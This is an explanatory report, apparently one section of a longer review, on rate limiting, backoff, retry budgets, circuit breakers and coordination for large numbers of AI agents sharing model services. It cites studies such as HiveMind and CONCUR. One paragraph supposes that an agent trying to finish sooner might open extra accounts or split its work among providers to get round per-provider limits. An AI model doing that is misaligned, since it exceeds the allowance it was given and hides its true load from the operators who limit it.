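Many services limit load with a token bucket, which holds up to B permits, called tokens, and gains r permits a second until it is full. Each request uses one, and if none are left, the service refuses the request or makes it wait. The service therefore admits at most B + rt requests in t seconds. With B = 20 and r = 10, a client can send 20 requests at once but no more than 620 in a minute.

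Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes such a system for its Claude models. The limits apply to a whole organization, so starting more agents does not raise its allowance. They usually count only the prompt tokens that don't come from the cache. An organization with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute can send 10 million if 80% of them come from the cache, but only 2 million if none do. The limit therefore allows fewer total tokens when each call takes more computation.

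Anthropic also limits how fast usage can grow. In any minute, an organization can exceed its recent peak only by a set amount, so Anthropic can refuse a burst that is below the ordinary limit. But these limits don't cap total usage across organizations, which could all increase their usage at the same time.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that one busy customer can fill a shared queue even when the system stays within its overall limit. AWS's *Multi-tenancy and resource optimization* says that a limit on incoming requests can miss long-running work that an admitted request starts elsewhere. It recommends limits at every shared layer, including the model, memory and tools.

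### Additive increase, multiplicative decrease

A fixed limit is hard to set when capacity changes. Under additive increase with multiplicative decrease (AIMD), which Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain analyzed in 1989, each sender searches for a suitable rate instead. It raises its rate by a fixed amount while there is no congestion and cuts it by a fixed fraction when there is.

Suppose two agents share a service that can take 100 requests a second. Every second, each agent raises its rate by one request a second, and both halve their rates when the total reaches 100:

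| Time | Rates before the cut | Rates after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 82 and 18 | 41 and 9 |
| 25 s | 66 and 34 | 33 and 17 |
| 50 s | 58 and 42 | 29 and 21 |
| 75 s | 54 and 46 | 27 and 23 |
| 100 s | 52 and 48 | 26 and 24 |

The rates converge because each halving also halves the difference between them, and adding the same amount to both leaves that difference unchanged. The total climbs from 50 to 100 between cuts, so the agents use 75% of the capacity on average. Cutting rates by a tenth instead of half would raise average use to 95%, but each cut would shrink the difference by only a tenth.

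*CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used additive increase, multiplicative decrease (AIMD) to control how many agents were active on a model server. When the agents used less than 20% of the cache, the controller let two more run. When they used more than 50% and the hit rate was below 20%, it halved the number allowed to run. With this control, 256 agents on eight graphics processors finished their tasks in 362 seconds instead of 1,480. A fixed cap on requests lengthened the run to 2,049 seconds, because agents lost their cached conversations while they waited.

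Lowering the 20% threshold to 10% lengthened the run to 2,894 seconds, almost twice as long as with no control. Chen and colleagues used the best settings from this comparison for their main results, so other workloads may benefit less. Their tests used fixed batches of agents, which can't show how the controller would handle a surge of new arrivals.

### Backoff, retry budgets and circuit breakers

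Exponential backoff makes a client wait longer after each failure, and jitter randomizes the wait so that clients don't all return together. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the formula

delay = random(0, 1) × min(20 s, base × 2ᵏ),

where k is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second, and so on. The base is 1 second if the service has rejected the request because of a rate limit and 0.05 seconds for most other temporary failures.

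Retries need to be spread over a longer period when there are more agents. If a service that can complete 300 requests a second turns away 1,000 agents at once, their retries must be spread over at least 3.3 seconds to stay within its capacity. For 10,000 agents, the minimum is 33 seconds, but the formula spreads retries over at most 20 seconds.

Backoff also only postpones work unless it keeps clients from sending other requests in the meantime. Brooker (2022) explains in *What is Backoff For?* that backoff reduces long-term overload when a limited number of clients each finish one request before starting the next. It does little when new clients keep arriving, because they don't know that others have backed off. Agents on a model server create partly open load, so backoff slows the calls within a session but not the arrival of new sessions.

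A retry budget directly limits the extra load from retries. AWS's newer retry system gives each client 500 permits and deducts 14 for a retry after an ordinary temporary failure. Successful requests restore permits. During a complete outage, the client can make 35 such retries before it stops retrying, though it still sends new requests.

A circuit breaker can stop new requests too. It has three states:

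- Closed: requests pass through while the breaker counts failures. If too many fail, it opens.
- Open: the breaker rejects every request immediately, which gives the service time to recover.
- Half-open: after a set time, the breaker lets a test request through. It closes if the request succeeds and opens again if it fails.

The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* warns that this switching is hard to test and can lengthen recovery. It recommends limiting retries with a token bucket instead, and retrying at only one layer of software to avoid stacked retries.

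### HiveMind

*HiveMind* describes a run on 15 April 2026 in which 11 coding agents shared one Anthropic account and one network proxy, a program that relays requests. Three agents failed with connection errors after using about 135,000 tokens between them. The paper attributes the failures to a lack of coordination, although the proxy itself may have caused the errors.

One proxy combines several of these controls. It limits the number of calls in progress using additive increase, multiplicative decrease (AIMD), raising the limit by 0.5 when responses are fast enough and halving it when they are slow or a call fails. It also tracks the provider's rate limits, retries failed calls with backoff and jitter, enforces a token budget for each agent, and prioritizes urgent tasks. Its circuit breaker opens when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, and tries again after 10 seconds.

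The main tests used simulated agents and a simulated provider:

| Agents | Provider's limit | Random errors | Agents that failed without HiveMind | Agents that failed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 requests a minute | none | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 requests a minute | none | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 requests a minute | none | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 requests a minute | none | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 60 requests a minute | 13% | 73% | 18% |
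| 20 | 20 requests a minute | 15% | 100% | 10% |

The jump from 0% to 100% between five and ten agents probably exaggerates what would happen with real agents. Each simulated agent failed permanently at its first unrecoverable error, whereas common client libraries retry. The developers did not test agents that retried on their own with backoff and jitter, so the results don't show how much a central proxy adds to that simpler method.

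Retries accounted for much of the benefit. In the 11-agent scenario, seven agents failed when the developers turned off retries, and nine failed when they kept only the limit on calls in progress. No agents failed with everything turned on, but two had failed in the main test of the same scenario, so a difference of one or two agents may be due to chance.

HiveMind was also tested with ten agents on each of two real local model servers. Every agent finished with or without it, so these tests mainly showed that the proxy added less than 3 milliseconds per request. The developers have not tested it at scale with a commercial provider or across several machines.

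### Making agents less alike

Developers can stagger agents' start times. If 1,000 agents spread their hourly calls over a minute, a service receives about 17 calls a second instead of 1,000 at once. Amazon gives each of its machines a fixed offset instead of a new random one each time, so that any overload recurs in a pattern engineers can recognize.

Choices are harder to vary, because telling agents to choose at random doesn't make them choose independently. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested groups of four agents, each told to participate in an activity with probability 1/3, independently of the others. When all four prompts contained the same identifier, all four agents made the same choice in 61% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of Gemini 3.8 Flash groups, compared with 18% and 40% expected by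 chance.

Agents often used the identifier as if it were a random number, participating when it fell in the lowest third of the range. Using different models may not solve this, since Sol and two Gemini models gave the same answer for 91–95% of identifiers when the target was between one fifth and one third.

Giving each agent its own random number worked much better. In a version of the task that did not tell agents to randomize, agents from three models participated exactly when their number was below 1/3, in all 768 answers. Developers can therefore generate the number in ordinary code, or use code to decide whether each agent participates.

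The rule for using the number also has to cover every agent. In the earlier experiment with two servers, where at most eight of nine jobs could succeed, Ezaki and colleagues told agents with a number below 0.22 to use the smaller server and let the rest choose. Groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents improved from 6.00 completed jobs to 7.33, but groups of GPT-6 Luna agents fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of the others chose the smaller server too. When the rule sent everyone else to the larger server, Haiku and GPT-6.1 Sol groups completed 7.46 jobs. A coordinator assigning the jobs could have completed eight.

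Lower correlation doesn't always improve results. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) reports a small pilot with the minority game in which private random numbers reduced the correlation between agents built on the more advanced model from about 0.25 to below 0.1 in two of three settings. The random numbers did not restore those agents' advantage over the others.

### Prices, quotas and shorter replies

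A busy service could charge more because each new request delays others. In the simplest queue, requests spend a combined λ/(μ − λ) seconds in the system for every second that passes. Differentiating this with respect to λ and subtracting the new request's own delay gives the delay it adds for everyone else:

λ/(μ − λ)².

For a service that can complete 100 requests a second, this grows quickly near full capacity:

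| Requests per second | Delay of one request | Total delay it adds for others |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| 90 | 100 ms | 0.9 s |
| 99 | 1 s | 99 s |

A constant price per token ignores this cost. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that providers account for it roughly, for example through discounts for work that can wait. But prices reduce load only if they affect what agents do. An agent told to finish its task at any cost will keep sending requests when prices rise, which increases its owner's bill without reducing load.

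The evidence on pricing is still limited. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) tests a pricing method only on synthetic data and treats each user as a single arrival, so it leaves out long sessions and retries. It warns against deploying such a policy based on simulation alone.

Quotas work even if agents ignore prices. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a team of agents sharing a daily pool of credit. No agent has a reason to save any, so the pool runs out early and even the agents that used little have to stop. Separate quotas prevent this but waste the share of any idle agent. Anthropic lets an organization cap each of its workspaces, and other workspaces can use what is left over, up to the organization's total limit.

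A service can also reduce the work in each request. *BeLLMan* (2025) proposes that an overloaded service add an instruction to each prompt asking the model for a shorter reply. With agents, this would help only if the shorter replies didn't lead to more calls.

Telling agents about congestion is less reliable. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) proposes managing congestion in a freight market through the information in agents' prompts. But when Ezaki and colleagues told agents how many others still had jobs, Haiku agents all kept choosing the same server. Luna agents spread out more with one format of the server report and less with another.

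### How controls fail

A limit on each agent doesn't cap the total as the number of agents grows. Each client has its own AWS retry budget, which isn't shared across processes or machines, so 1,000 agents with separate clients can make 35,000 retries during an outage before their budgets run out. AIMD (additive increase, multiplicative decrease) has a similar weakness because it gives each sender an equal share, so a user with nine agents gets 90% of a service shared with a user who has one.

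*AgentValve* (2026) demonstrates the problem for payments between agents. In its simulated networks, policies that did not limit the shared connection let one party with m identities spend m times the allowance. Limiting the connection that all the identities had to use kept total spending the same regardless of m.

Limiting each person or company, rather than each agent, requires knowing who runs the agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. An agent trying to finish sooner might also open more accounts or divide its work among providers, so each provider would see only part of its load.

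Clients can also return together after they back off. In a test where both servers worked normally, Ezaki and colleagues showed groups of 16 Luna agents how many requests each server had received. In all 12 groups, every agent first chose the larger server, the ten it rejected all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all moved back to the larger one. Jobs finished sooner when the agents could not see these counts.

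The service can cause clients to return all at once. AWS's software adds no jitter when a service specifies how long to wait, on the assumption that the service has already added it. If the service gives every client the same wait, they all come back together. Anthropic's monthly spending caps all reset at midnight UTC on the first of the month, although the limit on growth should soften any surge.

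A central controller can prevent some of these problems but becomes a shared point of failure. If HiveMind's proxy stops, every agent behind it loses access to the model. The June 2025 Google Cloud outage began in the software that checks customers' quotas. Letting agents bypass a failed controller keeps them working but removes the limit on their load. A safer fallback is to give each agent a small fixed allowance, provided the number of agents is also limited.

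### Is existing engineering enough?

Existing engineering methods can solve most of the problem for a single service. Token buckets, AIMD and limits on active programs are decades old, and in Valse and Jannesari's test, a limit on sessions restored all nine collapsed model servers. An operator can also refuse work above its own capacity without seeing the whole population of agents.

In the earlier example of three providers at 70% of capacity, if one fails, the other two rise to 105%. If refusing a request uses almost no capacity and clients don't retry, each can turn away about 5% of requests and keep serving the rest, without coordinating with the other.

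Ordinary rate limits on individual calls can protect a server and still ruin most of the agents' work. If a task needs 20 calls and each has an independent 5% chance of refusal, about 64% of tasks will lose at least one call. Refusing 5% of whole sessions at the start would affect only about 5% of tasks.

The opposing view is that no single operator sees the total load. The Amazon Builders' Library acknowledges that there is "almost no way to coordinate" retries across all clients of a distributed system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues more broadly that a company may see everything its own agents do and still miss a harmful pattern across many companies. It adds that providers may not discover that thousands of agents have the same backup until the main service fails, and that a market can crash while every server involved has spare capacity.

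The two views are therefore strongest for different failures. An operator can usually protect a service from overload by limiting whole sessions and total load, but can't ensure that other providers have room for the agents it turns away, or that agents using separate services don't all make the same choice. HiveMind, CONCUR and the experiments with model-server caches all tested controls at a single service or machine, so they provide no evidence on whether companies can coordinate effectively.

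Developers could act first by giving all their agents a shared retry budget, staggering their schedules and choosing different backups. Services could limit each customer's total use as well as their own total load. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a body coordinating several services run joint tests, collect incident reports and monitor combined demand. That body could also slow or pause activity when demand gets too high, much as exchanges halt trading.

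The report recommends keeping the trigger for such a pause secret so that agents can't exploit it. But well-behaved agents can't slow down in time if they don't know where the limit is. Anthropic, by contrast, reports the remaining allowance with its replies, and HiveMind uses such information to pause agents before they reach the limit.

On the open internet, no organization has the authority to impose a common limit. Developers and services would have to agree on one, and companies that limited their agents could lose out to those that did not.
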